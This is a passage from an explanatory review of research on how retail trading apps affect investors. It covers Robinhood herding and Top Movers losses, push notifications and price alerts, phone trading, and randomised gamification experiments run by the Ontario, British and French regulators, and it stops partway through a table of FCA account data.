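Some users had bought earlier at lower prices, so a fall after the herding day doesn't prove that users lost money as a group. Barber and colleagues therefore calculated an average purchase price and an average selling price for each episode, covering the 10 trading days before it and the 20 after. They treated people who already owned the stock as having bought it just before this period, and people who still owned it at the end as having sold it then. The group's return is the average selling price divided by the average purchase price, minus one.

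For example, suppose 1,000 users own a stock at $10, another 3,000 buy it at $14 during the rush, and the price ends at $12. The average purchase price is $13, so the group has lost 7.7% even though the stock has risen 20%. If only 1,000 had bought during the rush, the group would have broken even.

On average, users as a group lost 4.3% per episode, and did 5.5% worse than if they had put the same money into an S&P 500 index fund on the same days. Only 42% of purchases had beaten that fund by the end of the period. People who sold early did better, but there were about 18.7 million purchases and only 3.5 million sales before the end.

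These averages count every episode equally and assume that each owner held the same number of shares, so they don't measure the average loss per dollar. The losses were often small in dollar terms. The median account held about $240, so a 5.5% loss on all of it comes to about $13. To lose a serious amount this way, someone would have to buy during these episodes repeatedly or have a much larger account.

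### A crowd that did well overall

Welch (2022), in *The Wisdom of the Robinhood Crowd*, used the same ownership counts and reached a much more cheerful conclusion. He built one portfolio for the whole crowd, in which each stock's weight is

wᵢ = Nᵢ / ΣN

where Nᵢ is the number of users who own stock i and ΣN is the total number of holdings. A stock with twice as many owners gets twice the weight. In the December 2020 version of the paper, this portfolio beat a standard pricing model by about 1.3% a month between mid-2018 and mid-2020.

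Most of the crowd's portfolio was in large, heavily traded companies such as Apple, Ford and Disney. It also included some strange choices. At the end of 2019, the 27th most popular stock on the app was a 50-employee company that sold building materials and developed cannabis products, although more than 3,000 companies were worth more. That stock made up only 0.6% of the crowd's portfolio. Welch also gives users credit for buying during the market crash of March 2020 instead of panicking.

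There are reasons to be cautious about the 1.3%. Measured against the market alone, and adjusted for the portfolio's greater sensitivity to market movements, the advantage falls to 0.6% a month, which could easily be luck. Nearly all of the portfolio's lead over the market came between July 2019 and June 2020, when it earned 26.5% above the return on cash and the market earned 8.8%. In the previous year, the figures were 8.2% and 8.0%. Barber and colleagues built a slightly different version of the crowd's portfolio and found no reliable difference from what standard pricing models predict. Welch himself doesn't expect the performance to last, and argues only that users weren't easy for professionals to exploit.

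The returns on the crowd's portfolio may also differ a good deal from what users actually earned. As UCLA Anderson Review's *Puncturing the Small-Investors-are-Bad-Investors Narrative* points out, the counts are the same whether a user holds one share of a winner and 1,000 shares of a loser or the reverse. Welch tested his method on the 1990s brokerage accounts that Barber and Odean had studied. Its weights had a 97% correlation with those of a portfolio in which every household counts equally, but only 78% with those of a portfolio in which richer households count for more.

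### Why both results can be true

Herding stocks were a small part of what Robinhood's users owned. There were about nine herding episodes a day, and the stock involved had an average of about 2,500 owners by the close. Over 20 trading days, that makes roughly 445,000 holdings, or 3% of the 15 million that users had on an average day. If all holdings were the same size and nobody sold, a 4.7% loss on that 3% would reduce the value of all users' holdings by about 0.14% a month.

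The estimate of 1.3% a month has a margin of error of about one percentage point either way, so it is too imprecise to detect a cost of 0.14% a month. That cost would still add up to about 1.7% of the crowd's money over a year, far more than an index fund charges. People who had just bought the herding stocks would bear most of it, and everyone else would lose little or nothing.

The two papers also measure different activities. Welch looked at what people owned, and the crowd's holdings changed slowly. He compares his result with Barber and Odean's buy-and-hold benchmark, not with their active traders. Someone who bought Disney in 2018 and kept it counts in Welch's portfolio every day, while someone who bought a different fast-moving stock each morning and sold it each afternoon would hardly appear, even if they lost most of their money.

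### How much of the loss comes from the list

Investors also herded outside Robinhood. Barber and colleagues searched the trades of American retail investors as a whole for the most intense bursts of buying, selecting as many each day as they had found on Robinhood. Of the 4,884 Robinhood episodes, 3,567 (73%) were also on this second list. Some overlap is automatic, because the retail total includes Robinhood's customers, who made roughly 30% of the trades at the largest retail brokers in mid-2020. Even so, many people who had never opened the app were probably buying the same stocks on the same days because they had seen the same news or posts.

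However, stocks did worse after herding on Robinhood. After herding by retail investors in general, stocks trailed the market by 2.2% over 20 days, less than half the figure for Robinhood episodes. The researchers also tracked portfolios that held each stock for five days. Stocks that only Robinhood's users had rushed into lost about 0.5% a day after adjusting for risk. Those that appeared only in the general retail data lost less than 0.2% a day, and those in both groups lost about 0.7%. The difference could be due to the app or to its inexperienced users.

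The cutoff test shows that a place on the list attracted buyers, and the price data show that users lost money after the biggest rushes. The paper does not link these findings by comparing later returns for stocks just above and just below $300 million. The jump of 96 owners is a third of the roughly 290 gained in the median herding episode, so the list may have contributed substantially to some rushes. But the companies in the cutoff test were not all herding stocks, and nobody knows whether removing a third of the buyers would remove a third of the loss.

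The list could also hurt a user without moving the price, by leading them to buy a stock that was about to fall anyway. Ownership counts don't show what that user would have bought without the list. Randomised experiments with lists of top-traded stocks are a better way to test this.

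## Push notifications and trading by phone

A list of fast-moving stocks only affects people who have already opened the app. A push notification can reach people while they are at work or watching television, so it can prompt a visit that would not otherwise have happened. A chatbot that messages first can do the same.

Notifications, and phones themselves, could change how people trade in three ways. They can remind people of an investment they weren't thinking about, steer them towards one asset rather than another, or remove the time they would have spent thinking before they trade. These effects have different remedies. Sending fewer notifications would remind people less often, while a compulsory pause before each order would give them time to think.

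### Messages from a CFD broker

In February 2017 a broker selling CFDs under a UK licence began sending customers short, standard messages about individual shares. A typical message reported that a share was down by more than 5.2%. *Attention triggers and investors' risk-taking* (Arnold, Pelster and Subrahmanyam, 2022) examined the effect of more than 20 million of these messages. Each message gave information that was already public: a price move of at least 3% in a day, a run of at least 15% over several days, or the date of a company's next earnings report.

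Customers chose their leverage separately for each trade, up to ten times their own money. The researchers could therefore distinguish the risk a customer chose from the riskiness of the share. They compared each recipient's last trade in the week before a message with the recipient's first trade in the named share during the 24 hours after it. They did the same for customers who traded that share at the same time but had received no message about it. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison:

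effect = (R₂ − R₁) − (N₂ − N₁)

R is the average leverage of recipients and N is that of non-recipients, with 1 marking the average before the message and 2 the average after it. For example, if recipients go from 5.0 to 5.3 while non-recipients go from 4.8 to 4.9, recipients' leverage rose by 0.3. It would probably have risen by 0.1 without the message, as non-recipients' leverage did, so the message accounts for 0.2.

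The estimated increase in leverage was 0.19, which the paper expresses as 19 percentage points. This is much less than a 19% increase. A customer who puts up $1,000 takes a position about $187 larger than they otherwise would, and a 10% fall in the share price costs them about $19 more.

Men increased their leverage by 0.20 and women by 0.07, though the increase for women could be due to chance. Customers under 35 increased theirs by 0.21 and those aged 55 or over by 0.14. The increase was slightly larger for people with less trading experience. Customers with an unrealised loss raised their leverage by 0.15, while those with an unrealised gain barely changed theirs.

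Most messages had no visible effect. Customers clicked on 8.2% of them, and traded the named share within a day of receiving 1.39% of them. Half of those trades came within 1.35 hours. Arnold and colleagues estimate that each message produced about 0.014 extra trades in the named share over the next day, or one for every 71 messages. Trading in other shares didn't change, so customers weren't just switching between shares. They may, however, have brought forward trades they would have made later.

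Much of the messages' effect seems to come from steering people towards a particular share. If the messages had only reminded people that they had a trading account, trading in other shares should have risen too. The broker also sent 87% of its first messages about a share to customers who had never traded that share or looked it up on the broker's website.

The researchers could not assign messages at random in this study, unlike in a laboratory experiment such as the one in *Digital engagement practices* (2024), by the FCA, Britain's financial regulator. The broker was more likely to message people who had recently looked up the share, and they may have been about to take a risk anyway. But the increase in leverage was about the same when the researchers left those people out. It also appeared when they compared recipients' trades with those the same people had made in the same share, after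 similar price moves, before the broker started sending messages. The effect disappeared when they pretended that the messages had arrived one, two or three days earlier.

Trades made after a message earned neither more nor less than other trades. The researchers caution that this doesn't settle the long-run effect, because customers who trade more pay more in costs, which were 0.24% each time they closed a position. The study shows that messages increase trading and risk, but not that recipients ended up with less money.

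### Robinhood's price alerts

Robinhood automatically alerts customers when a stock they own or have put on a watchlist rises or falls 5% from the previous day's close. Moss (2022), in *How Do Brokerages' Digital Engagement Practices Affect Retail Investor Information Processing*, examined about 279,000 occasions between 2017 and 2020 when a stock crossed either threshold. American trading records don't identify customers, so Moss picked out small investors' trades from the fractions of a cent in their prices.

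A stock that moves 5% attracts traders with or without an alert, so Moss adjusted for trading by professionals, who respond to the same price moves but generally don't get Robinhood's alerts. After this adjustment, small investors made about eight more trades in the 15 minutes after an alert about a rise, an increase of 27% from the 29 trades in the 15 minutes before. Alerts about falls produced about six extra trades. Trading returned to its earlier level within about an hour of an alert about a rise.

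Moss found that the jump at 4%, where Robinhood sends no alert, was about 85% smaller than the one at 5%, and that there was no significant jump at 5% when Robinhood's systems were down. These findings suggest that investors react mainly to the alert rather than to 5% being a round number.

The 27% increase is for small investors at all brokers, so the effect on Robinhood's own customers must have been larger. If Robinhood customers made 30–45% of small investors' trades before an alert and all of the extra trades after it, their trading rose by 60–90%. Even so, Moss estimates that only about 1% of Robinhood customers who owned the stock traded it in the hour after an alert.

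This is the clearest evidence that alerts act as reminders, because most recipients already owned the stock. But they also responded to the alert's content. Sales made up 75% of the extra trades after a rise, and purchases made up 83% after a fall. The disposition effect is the tendency to sell stocks that have gone up and keep those that have gone down. *Fast-Thinking Attention and the Disposition Effect* (Glaze, 2022) found that quick, intuitive attention strengthens this tendency, although other evidence suggests that attention can weaken it.

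### Are alerts useful information?

Brokers argue that alerts help customers. One told its customers that alerts "save time and help investors catch what they need to know", according to The Irish Times' *Price alerts will make you poorer not richer* (2023). This argument is reasonable, because a customer with a leveraged position needs to know when the price falls sharply, and an alert saves them from checking the app all day.

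Moss tested whether small investors' trades became better informed after an alert by checking how well their balance of buying and selling predicted the stock's return over the following week. After alerts about rises, the prediction improved by less than a tenth of a percentage point for a typical difference in that balance, and after alerts about falls it showed no clear change. So alerts didn't noticeably worsen small investors' trades as a group, but they hardly improved them. The test compares trades before and after alerts, so it can't show how customers would have done over a year without alerts.

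Customers also seem to be influenced by how an app displays information. Robinhood shows a company's actual and expected earnings on a chart whose scale adjusts to fit the past four quarters. If all those figures lie between $1.00 and $1.04 a share, a company that earns $1.04 when analysts expected $1.00 appears to have had an exceptional quarter, even if its shares cost $200 and the extra four cents hardly matter. Moss found that after an alert, investors responded to the size of the surprise on the chart rather than its size relative to the share price. The effect was modest, but an app could use it to steer people while giving them accurate information.

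The Irish Times reports that 932 investors in Taiwan who used price alerts did about 2% a year worse than a control group who didn't. The researchers blamed overconfidence and excessive trading. But these investors chose to use alerts, and people who choose them may already be keener to trade.

Technical faults provide a better way to separate the effect of an alert from the effect of the news it carries. Minxia Chen's *Push to Read and Trade* uses the fact that about 7% of one platform's notifications never arrive, because of problems such as network congestion. People who received a notification and people who missed it had clicked on stocks equally often in the 24 hours before it was sent. In the hour afterwards, those who received it clicked about 3% more, and the increase was much larger for stocks they owned. These preliminary results are good evidence that alerts act as reminders,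 since the news was available to both groups. However, the results cover clicks, and people can click on a stock without risking any money.

The best evidence that steering loses people money comes from fund recommendations. In *The Effect of Product Recommendations on Online Investor Behaviors*, Zhu, He and Hu (2023) studied a large e-commerce platform that sells funds, using a regression discontinuity design like the one for Robinhood's Top Movers list. Recommended funds attracted more purchases, and the buyers then earned worse returns. Both effects were strongest among people of low socioeconomic status.

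### The same investor on a phone and elsewhere

Phones might affect trading even without notifications. In *Smart(Phone) Investing?*, Kalda, Loos and colleagues (2021) studied customers of two German banks, more than 18,000 of whom used the banks' trading apps between 2010 and 2017. They compared purchases that the same person made in the same month by phone and through other channels, such as a computer. Any difference therefore cannot be explained by phone users being keener on risk than other people, or by a person's attitude changing from one month to the next.

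The table shows how purchases by phone differed. "Lottery-type" assets are low-priced and volatile, with occasional large gains in the past. Past winners are the top tenth of assets by return over the previous year, and past losers are the bottom tenth. The Sharpe ratio is the return in excess of the return on cash, divided by volatility, so a lower ratio means less reward for the risk.

| Measure | Average among phone users before their first phone trade | Difference when buying by phone |
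|---|---|---|
| Shares and share funds | 68% of purchases | +15.9 points |
| Lottery-type assets | 12% of purchases | +5.6 points |
| Past winners | 17% of purchases | +8.7 points |
| Past losers | 9% of purchases | +6.6 points |
| Volatility of the asset | 22% a year | +7.4 points |
| Sharpe ratio over the next 12 months | 0.39 | −0.14 |

Assets bought by phone also returned 0.6 percentage points less, relative to the market, over the next 12 months. On the average phone purchase of about €4,000, that comes to €24. The calculation assumes customers held each asset for a year, so it measures the quality of their choices rather than what they earned.

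Customers choose which trades to make by phone, so they might use the phone for gambles they would otherwise have made on a computer. If so, their other purchases should have become safer once they had the app. Kalda and colleagues found that these purchases became slightly riskier after a customer's first phone trade. Some customers may have started using the app because they wanted to take more risk, so the researchers also used the different launch dates of one bank's iPhone and Android apps. In that analysis, purchases made without the phone changed little.

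That second test might have missed a small shift. Phone users made only about 15% of their trades by phone. If they had simply moved their lottery-type purchases to the phone, the share of such assets in their other purchases would have fallen by only about 0.8 percentage points.

The researchers also tested whether the apps nudged people towards risky assets by displaying the day's biggest movers. They excluded the 100 best- and worst-performing stocks of each day, and separately looked only at funds, which the apps didn't feature in this way. The phone effects remained strong, so they concluded that nudges do not mechanically explain them. This conclusion is limited because they had little information about what earlier versions of the apps displayed, and neither test isolates the effect of notifications. The effects were similar on iPads, so screen size doesn't seem to explain them.

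Their preferred explanation is that phones encourage quick, intuitive decisions. Most of the effects were stronger between 5 p.m. and 10 p.m., when people are more likely to be tired or relaxing, than during market hours. They were weaker between 8 a.m. and 9 a.m., although the national exchanges are closed then too. This fits the idea that phones remove time to think, but the evidence is indirect, because people may also look for different kinds of investment in the evening. In the CFD study, customers who read up on a share after clicking a message increased their leverage by as much as those who didn't, so extra information alone may not slow anyone down. A broker could test the idea directly by making a random group of customers wait ten minutes before their phone orders went through.

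### An app launch in China

Riskier purchases by phone don't necessarily reduce what people earn overall. In *Mobile Apps, Trading Behaviors, and Portfolio Performance*, Liu, Mithas and colleagues (2025) followed 20,665 customers of a large Chinese securities firm from a year before it launched its app in December 2013 until November 2015. They used data on other investors to estimate how each adopter's portfolio would have done without the app, and found no overall effect on performance.

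They attribute this to two opposing effects. The app made it easier for busy people to trade when they wanted to, but it also encouraged them to chase trends. UNSW Business School's *How mobile apps rewired investor brains (but didn't boost returns)* reports an 8.3% reduction in time constraints and a 2.1% increase in trend-chasing. These percentages measure different things, so they can't show by themselves that the effects cancel out.

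Investors who made about half their trades by phone did best, gaining about 1.63% a month. That would compound to about 21% over a year, which is hard to attribute to the choice of device. People who switch sensibly between a phone and a computer are probably more careful investors to begin with.

The Chinese and German results are compatible. If 15% of a person's purchases are by phone and those purchases return 0.6 points less over a year, the average return on all their purchases falls by only about 0.09 points, which would be hard to detect in a study of whole portfolios. The loss would be larger for someone who trades only by phone, as Robinhood's customers had to in its early years. Kalda and colleagues also found that the phone effects were on average 23% stronger among less experienced investors.

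Trading by phone can also cost people who don't do it. *Smartphone Trading Technology, Investor Behavior, and Mutual Fund Performance* examines the launch of a large investment adviser's app. Customers who adopted the app traded more and reacted more strongly to funds' short-term returns. The funds most exposed to these customers then performed worse, probably because they had to trade more to handle the money moving in and out. Everyone in a fund shares its trading costs, including investors who never installed the app.

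## Points, badges and leaderboards in randomised experiments

The field evidence on lists, alerts and phones is limited because the researchers rarely chose who saw a feature. Several regulators and academics have instead built imitation trading apps and given each feature to a random group of volunteers. With enough volunteers, the groups should be alike in everything except the feature, so any difference in trading comes from the feature or from chance. The drawback is that the volunteers trade for only a few minutes, with play money or very small sums.

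### Points and a list of popular stocks

*Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022) reports an experiment by the Ontario Securities Commission (OSC), which regulates investment firms in the Canadian province. For the experiment, 2,430 Canadians each invested $10,000 of play money in six invented stocks, whose prices followed those of real, very small technology companies. They could trade without fees over seven simulated weeks. Everyone received about $1 for taking part and up to $1.70 more depending on their final balance.

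A third of the volunteers used a plain app, and another third received 100 points each time they bought or sold a stock. Since 1,200 points were worth one cent, even someone who traded every stock every week could earn only about eight cents from points. People with the plain app made 18.4 trades on average. Points raised that by 7.2 trades (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 9.0), or 39%, although the points for those extra trades were worth about 0.6 cents.

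Money can hardly explain this. People may enjoy watching their points total go up, which would also apply in a real app. Volunteers in an unfamiliar exercise may also take points as a hint about what they are supposed to do, which would matter less to someone trading with their own savings. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

The remaining volunteers saw a list of three "top traded" stocks, which changed each week. They made about as many trades as people with the plain app (estimated difference 0.6, confidence interval −1.0 to 2.2). But the listed stocks made up 50% of the value they traded, compared with 44% for people without the list. The OSC calls this a 14% increase, because six percentage points is about 14% of 44.

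The Robinhood evidence showed that a place on Top Movers attracted buyers, but not what those buyers would have done otherwise. Participants in Ontario's experiment would mostly have traded something else. However, the experiment can't show what switching costs investors. Its prices came from historical records, so a rush of buyers couldn't push a stock's price too high, as it can in a real market.

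Neither points nor the list changed how well people spread their money across stocks. Average final balances ranged from $12,395 to $12,516, and the differences were not statistically significant. The OSC had not expected a difference in balances, because extra trades cost nothing in this game.

### Following other traders

In the OSC's 2024 follow-up, *Gamification Revisited*, 3,509 Canadians played a similar game with one of four social features or none. One group saw a feed of invented posts by other traders. A second saw a table of how many users had bought and sold each stock, and a third saw the exact trades of a "high performing" user, which they could copy by hand. These three features promoted the same stocks in the same weeks. A fourth group saw a leaderboard that ranked people by their weekly return.

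The feed raised the promoted stocks' share of trading by 12%, and the trader to copy raised it by 18%. The table had no effect. The OSC thinks effort explains the difference, because people can act directly on a list of exact trades but have to interpret a table of numbers. Real copy trading is often automatic, so its effect could be larger.

The OSC had predicted that all four features would increase the number of trades, but none did. People with the plain app made about 18 trades. Those who could copy the trader on display didn't trade noticeably more, although that trader made 22 trades. People with the feed made about two fewer trades than those with the plain app, a difference that could be due to chance. People with the leaderboard made 2.5 fewer, a statistically significant fall of 14%.

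To explain this fall, the OSC looked at where people stood on the leaderboard. Those near the top and bottom traded less than those in the middle. Perhaps leaders protect their position and stragglers give up. Or trading rarely could lead to an extreme rank, because someone who puts everything into one stock and leaves it there will often finish near the top or the bottom.

Copying may also affect people who don't do it. The French markets regulator (AMF) reports in *Gamification tends to increase investment risk taking, according to behavioural finance experiment* that when people could copy the best performer, 20% did. Everyone took more risk, including those who made their own decisions. Women responded less than men to the game elements but were more likely to copy.

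### A British test with fees and a rival task

The FCA designed its experiment so that trading cost money and took up time. It recruited 9,140 people in the UK, about half of whom used trading apps. Each started with 50p, labelled as 10,000 experimental pounds, to divide among nine shares and funds. Prices then moved for five minutes, each representing a year. Every investment had an expected growth of 4% a minute, whatever its risk, and after the initial purchases each trade cost 2% of its value. The best plan was therefore to invest everything at the start, make no more trades, and switch to another screen that paid a penny for each short code typed correctly.

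Each person saw one feature or none. Notifications about price moves popped up every 15 seconds on both screens. In the points version, each purchase after the initial ones had a 70% chance of earning points towards a £10 prize draw, which was worth about a tenth of a penny per person. The other features were prices that flashed red or green and a leaderboard of the highest returns. The table compares each group with people who saw no feature, and asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

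| Feature | Trades (13.6 without it) | Riskiest investments' share of final portfolio (30%) | Return (22.3%) | Codes typed (15.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notifications | +1.5* | +1.6 points | −1.3 points | −3.8* |
| Points and prize draw | +1.6* | +1.6 points | +1.0 points | −3.1* |
| Leaderboard | +0.6 | +2.0 points | 0.0 points | −2.2* |
| Flashing prices | 0.0 | −0.4 points | −1.0 points | −1.1* |

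Notifications raised the number of trades by 11%, and points with a prize draw raised it by 12%. Flashing prices made no difference, and the confidence interval rules out a change of much more than 5% in either direction. The leaderboard result is less certain, with an interval from about −1% to +10%, so a leaderboard could have nearly as much effect as notifications. But this result and the fall in Ontario give little support to the idea that ranking people by their returns makes them trade more often.

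The FCA's estimates imply that the leaderboard raised the number of trades by about 28% among volunteers who answered at most one of three basic finance questions correctly, compared with 1% among everyone else. Only about 13% of the volunteers were in the first group, so the overall average understates their response. Women responded more than men to notifications and points. People with gambling-like investing habits didn't respond more strongly than others, although only about 40% of the sample answered the questions used to identify them.

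### What the British test found about risk

No feature led people in general to finish with a significantly riskier or less diversified portfolio, but notifications and points did make the trades along the way riskier. Without any feature, 36% of trades were in the riskiest investments. Notifications raised this share by 3.5 percentage points (a 10% increase), and points raised it by 2 percentage points (6%). The paper's summary gives the increase from notifications as 8%, but the main text gives 10%, which matches the regression results.

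Notifications mentioned only medium- and high-risk shares, so they could have steered people towards risk directly. People could earn points for any purchase, so the effect of points is harder to explain. The FCA suggests that people bought and sold more risky investments, which would make their trades riskier without changing what they held at the end.

Under-35s were an exception. Those shown any feature other than flashing prices finished with riskier portfolios than those shown none. The increases, converted from the regression coefficients, were between 4 and 5 percentage points. Among people aged 35 and over, there was almost no change.

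The finding about under-35s deserves attention because trading apps attract young customers, but it needs to be replicated. The FCA compared all four features with the same control group, which saw none of them, and in that group the under-35s held slightly safer portfolios than older participants. If that difference was a fluke, it would make every feature appear to increase risk among the young. The FCA also divided the sample in several other ways, which makes a chance finding more likely.

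### Why the test couldn't detect the cost

No feature significantly reduced returns, even though people who traded more earned less. Each extra trade was associated with a return about 0.11 percentage points lower, mostly because of the fee. Notifications caused about 1.5 extra trades, so they should have reduced the average return by roughly 0.16 points.

The experiment had almost no chance of detecting such a small loss. Some of the investments had prices modelled on a cryptocurrency, and luck made individual returns vary with a standard deviation of about 28.6 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups, when individual results have a standard deviation of s, each group needs about

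n = 2 × (2.8 × s / d)²

people. With s = 28.6 and d = 0.16, that is about half a million people in each group. The FCA had about 1,800. A longer test would help, because trading costs add up steadily while good and bad luck partly cancel out. If people kept trading at the same rate, a test a hundred times as long would need roughly a hundredth as many people.

The design also excluded one of the main ways real investors lose money, which is choosing bad investments. All nine investments had the same expected return, so people could reduce their expected returns only by paying fees or leaving money uninvested. People with notifications left slightly more uninvested than those without any feature, and people with the leaderboard left slightly less, which was a small advantage in this game.

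The null result is therefore weak evidence that the features are harmless, and it is not evidence that they cause harm. The 2% fee is far higher than the cost of trading a large company's shares on a free app.

### Measuring diverted attention

The typing task measured what people give up when an app holds their attention, which brokerage records can't show. This was W in the earlier model of impulsive users, and here its price was a penny per code.

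All four features in this experiment reduced the number of codes people typed: flashing prices by 8%, the leaderboard by 15%, points by 20% and notifications by 25%. The lost attention cost people with notifications about 3.8p in typing income, nearly 50 times the expected 0.08p cost of their extra trades.

That ratio would be very different for someone with a large portfolio and no other use for their time. The figure for notifications may also partly reflect interruption, because a message covered part of the typing screen for ten seconds out of every fifteen. Flashing prices and the leaderboard appeared only on the trading screen, so they give clearer evidence that a feature can keep people in an app. They did this without significantly increasing the number of trades, so a broker that counted only trades would have missed the effect.

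The extra attention didn't make people better informed. People given a feature opened the pages on risk and past performance no more often than people without one, and those with flashing prices opened them slightly less often (11.2 times compared with 12.3).

### Confetti, badges and the people who like them

People choose their own apps, but experiments that assign features at random leave out this choice by design. In *Trading Gamification and Investor Behavior*, Chapkovski, Khapko and Zoican assigned volunteers to a simple trading app or to one with features such as confetti and achievement badges, and also examined which kind of platform people preferred.

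The FCA describes an earlier version of the experiment, in which volunteers traded one risky asset over four five-minute rounds, with a new price every five seconds. In the published results, confetti and badges raised trading volume by 5.17% on average. People with lower financial literacy were more likely to prefer the gamified platform. Participants who preferred it traded more erratically, while those who preferred the plain platform tended to trade against recent price movements.

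Chapkovski and colleagues found that 70% of the difference in trading between gamified and plain platforms came from self-selection and only 30% from gamification. To see how such a split works, call people who prefer the gamified app "fans", and let Y be the average amount that a group trades on a given app. Then

Y(gamified, fans) − Y(plain, others) = [Y(gamified, fans) − Y(plain, fans)] + [Y(plain, fans) − Y(plain, others)]

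The first bracket is the effect of the gamified app on its fans. The second is the difference between fans and other people when both use the plain app. Suppose fans trade $150 on the gamified app and would trade $135 on the plain one, while other people trade $100 on the plain one. The total gap is $50. The app accounts for $15 (30%) of it, and the kind of people who choose the app accounts for $35 (70%). Researchers can't observe the $135 in everyday data, because fans mostly use the app they prefer, but they can measure it by assigning people to apps at random.

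If the same split held for real brokers, a simple comparison between their customers would overstate the effect of gamification more than threefold. But this is only one experiment on confetti and badges, and it measured trading volume rather than losses. The split could be different for notifications or easy access to leverage.

Even with self-selection, designers are partly responsible for the trading if confetti attracts people who understand little about investing and would otherwise have stayed out of the market. These experiments can't measure that effect, because everyone in them has already agreed to trade. They also can't show whether a feature leads people to deposit more money or use more leverage, a limit the FCA acknowledges in its own test.

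### Price alerts and mistaken beliefs

Chapkovski and colleagues also tested price alerts, which helped people who started with accurate beliefs to learn but reinforced the mistakes of those who started with inaccurate ones.

In the version the FCA describes, volunteers received an alert after three price rises or three falls in a row. When past prices had no bearing on future ones, the alert was useless for predicting what would happen next. Some people ignored it, but others assumed that a run had to end, so they sold after rises and bought after falls. Robinhood's customers traded in a similar way after real alerts, although some may have had good reasons to sell.

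So an alert can have little effect on the average quality of trades while helping some people and hurting others. That may be one reason small investors' trades hardly became better informed after Robinhood's alerts. Accuracy is also a poor standard for judging a notification, since every alert in the experiment was true and could still hurt some people.

### Why the effects range from 5% to 39%

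The largest and smallest estimates come from tests of quite different features. The Ontario experiment gave people points for every trade. Confetti and badges are closer to decoration, and people may stop noticing them once the novelty wears off. The 39% estimate measures the effect of rewarding trading itself, and it would be a mistake to apply it to gamification in general.

Ontario's points and Britain's points with a prize draw are more alike, yet Ontario's raised trading by 39% and Britain's by 12%. The FCA suggests that fees may explain the difference, since its British participants paid 2% on each trade and Ontario's paid nothing. The British participants also had a paid alternative to trading, while the Canadians had little else to do. The British were already making a trade every 22 seconds on average, which left less room for an increase, while the typical Ontario participant took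 more than 12 minutes per trade.

The measures also differ, since the 39% and 12% figures are for the number of trades and the 5.17% is for trading volume. In the British test, points raised the number of trades by 12% but the number of shares bought by only 7%, so a feature's effect can look smaller when researchers measure volume.

No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. Ontario's test is closer to a commission-free app because it charged no fees, while Britain's is more realistic in giving people other ways to spend their time. In both tests, the sums at stake were too small for participants to mind losing them.

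### Using the same tools to improve choices

A badge's effect depends on what people must do to earn it. The FCA describes a laboratory experiment for the French regulator in which people took more risk when badges rewarded holding a risky portfolio and less when they rewarded holding a safe one. Confetti and encouraging messages made no difference to risk-taking.

Ontario's regulator later tested whether game elements could encourage people to diversify. More than 4,000 Canadians invested $10,000 of play money in eight stocks, according to the regulator's investor-education site, GetSmarterAboutMoney.ca. Some saw a live diversification score out of 100, some set a diversification goal and tracked their progress, and others earned badges for diversifying or saw a leaderboard ranking people by score. Each feature increased diversification by 3.5% to 4.5%.

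These gains are small. The average diversification score in the 2022 experiment was about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a 4% increase would be less than 0.03. By contrast, the OSC mentions an American app whose owners reported that customers who used its diversification tool had portfolios twice as diversified as those of customers who didn't. The tools and measures differ, but self-selection probably also explains much of the difference between the two results, since people who open a diversification tool tend to be interested in diversifying.

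*Pop-ups Pay Off* (Iannotta, Hartinger and Agasisti, 2026) reports a larger improvement. The researchers randomly divided 704 undergraduates in Milan into three groups. One group did nothing between two questionnaires. Another read some short investment lessons and played a 20-round trading game with a €3 stake. The third had the same lessons and game, plus five pop-up messages on common pitfalls, including poor diversification, overtrading and herd behaviour. The messages gave no hints about how to win.

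About two weeks later, students who had played the basic game scored 7–8% higher on financial knowledge than those who had done nothing. Those whose game had pop-ups scored 15–16% higher. The researchers also asked the students to divide money among the game's assets, and calculated the Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of each answer. It was 27% higher after the basic game and 38% higher after the version with pop-ups, although the difference between the two was not statistically significant. During the game, students who saw the pop-ups had a Sharpe ratio 51% higher than those who didn't, and put more of their money into risky assets.

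The percentages for the Sharpe ratio partly reflect the unusual assets, some of which always moved in opposite directions. A student who put about 24% of their money into one such asset and 76% into another would have gained about 6% in every round without risk. No student found this combination, but even moving partway towards it raises the Sharpe ratio a lot. Such pairs don't exist in real markets, so the same improvement in judgement would raise the ratio less there.

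The pop-ups also stayed on screen for 20 seconds, and students couldn't skip them. Iannotta and colleagues therefore tested the messages together with a compulsory pause, which may have helped by itself. Another group shown blank pop-ups for 20 seconds could have separated the two effects.

About 31% of the students dropped out, and those assigned to a game had more to complete. The researchers report that their main results hold after allowing for this, but they had not registered their plan in advance. The later test used a hypothetical portfolio, so it doesn't show whether the students would trade less, or choose better, with their own savings in a real app.

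## Losses in real accounts, and how much is due to who chooses the app

*Playing the market* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2025), a study published by the FCA, examined customer records from several of Britain's largest trading apps to find out whether people end up poorer on apps full of notifications and prize draws. Customers of the apps with the most engagement features traded more and had large losses more often. But most of the difference was associated with cryptocurrency and CFDs, which only those apps sold, so the researchers couldn't tell how much the features themselves had cost customers.

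### Records from Britain's largest apps

The firms supplied trades, holdings and log-ins for a random sample of their customers. The data cover seven months, in three stretches between November 2021 and November 2022, including one when the market was rising slightly and one when it was falling. The researchers matched 63% of customers to their files at a credit reference agency, which records people's debts and missed payments. They used these files to estimate each person's take-home income and identify who had fallen behind on debts. The final sample was the 176,159 customers whose portfolio exceeded £100 at some point in the study, about 107,000 of whom had a credit file.

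They then counted the engagement features on each app, such as leaderboards, notifications and default amounts for investing or leverage. Low-feature apps had none or one, medium-feature apps two to four, and high-feature apps five or more. The count is a crude measure because it weights every feature equally, and the experiments found that some features matter much more than others.

| | Low (0–1) | Medium (2–4) | High (5 or more) |
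|---|---|---|---|
| Median age | 40 | 33 | 34 |
| Men | 76% | 77% | 83% |
| Median take-home income | £43,839 | £34,596 | £33,654 |
| Median peak portfolio | £13,348 | £852 | £1,255 |
| Account open more than three years | 53% | 8% | 12% |
| Median time in the app per month | 12 minutes | 13 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Median trades per month | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Average trades per month | 1.0 | 2.6 | 15 |
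| Day traded at least once | 3.2% | 8.7% | 24% |
| Realised any gain or loss | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Had a large loss | 7% | 4% | 10% |

The median customer of a high-feature app made seven times as many trades as the median customer of a low-feature app, though neither traded much. The rates in the table work out to about five trades versus one over seven months, so rounding may have inflated the ratio. The averages are much higher than the medians because a minority traded heavily. CFD users averaged 54 trades a month.

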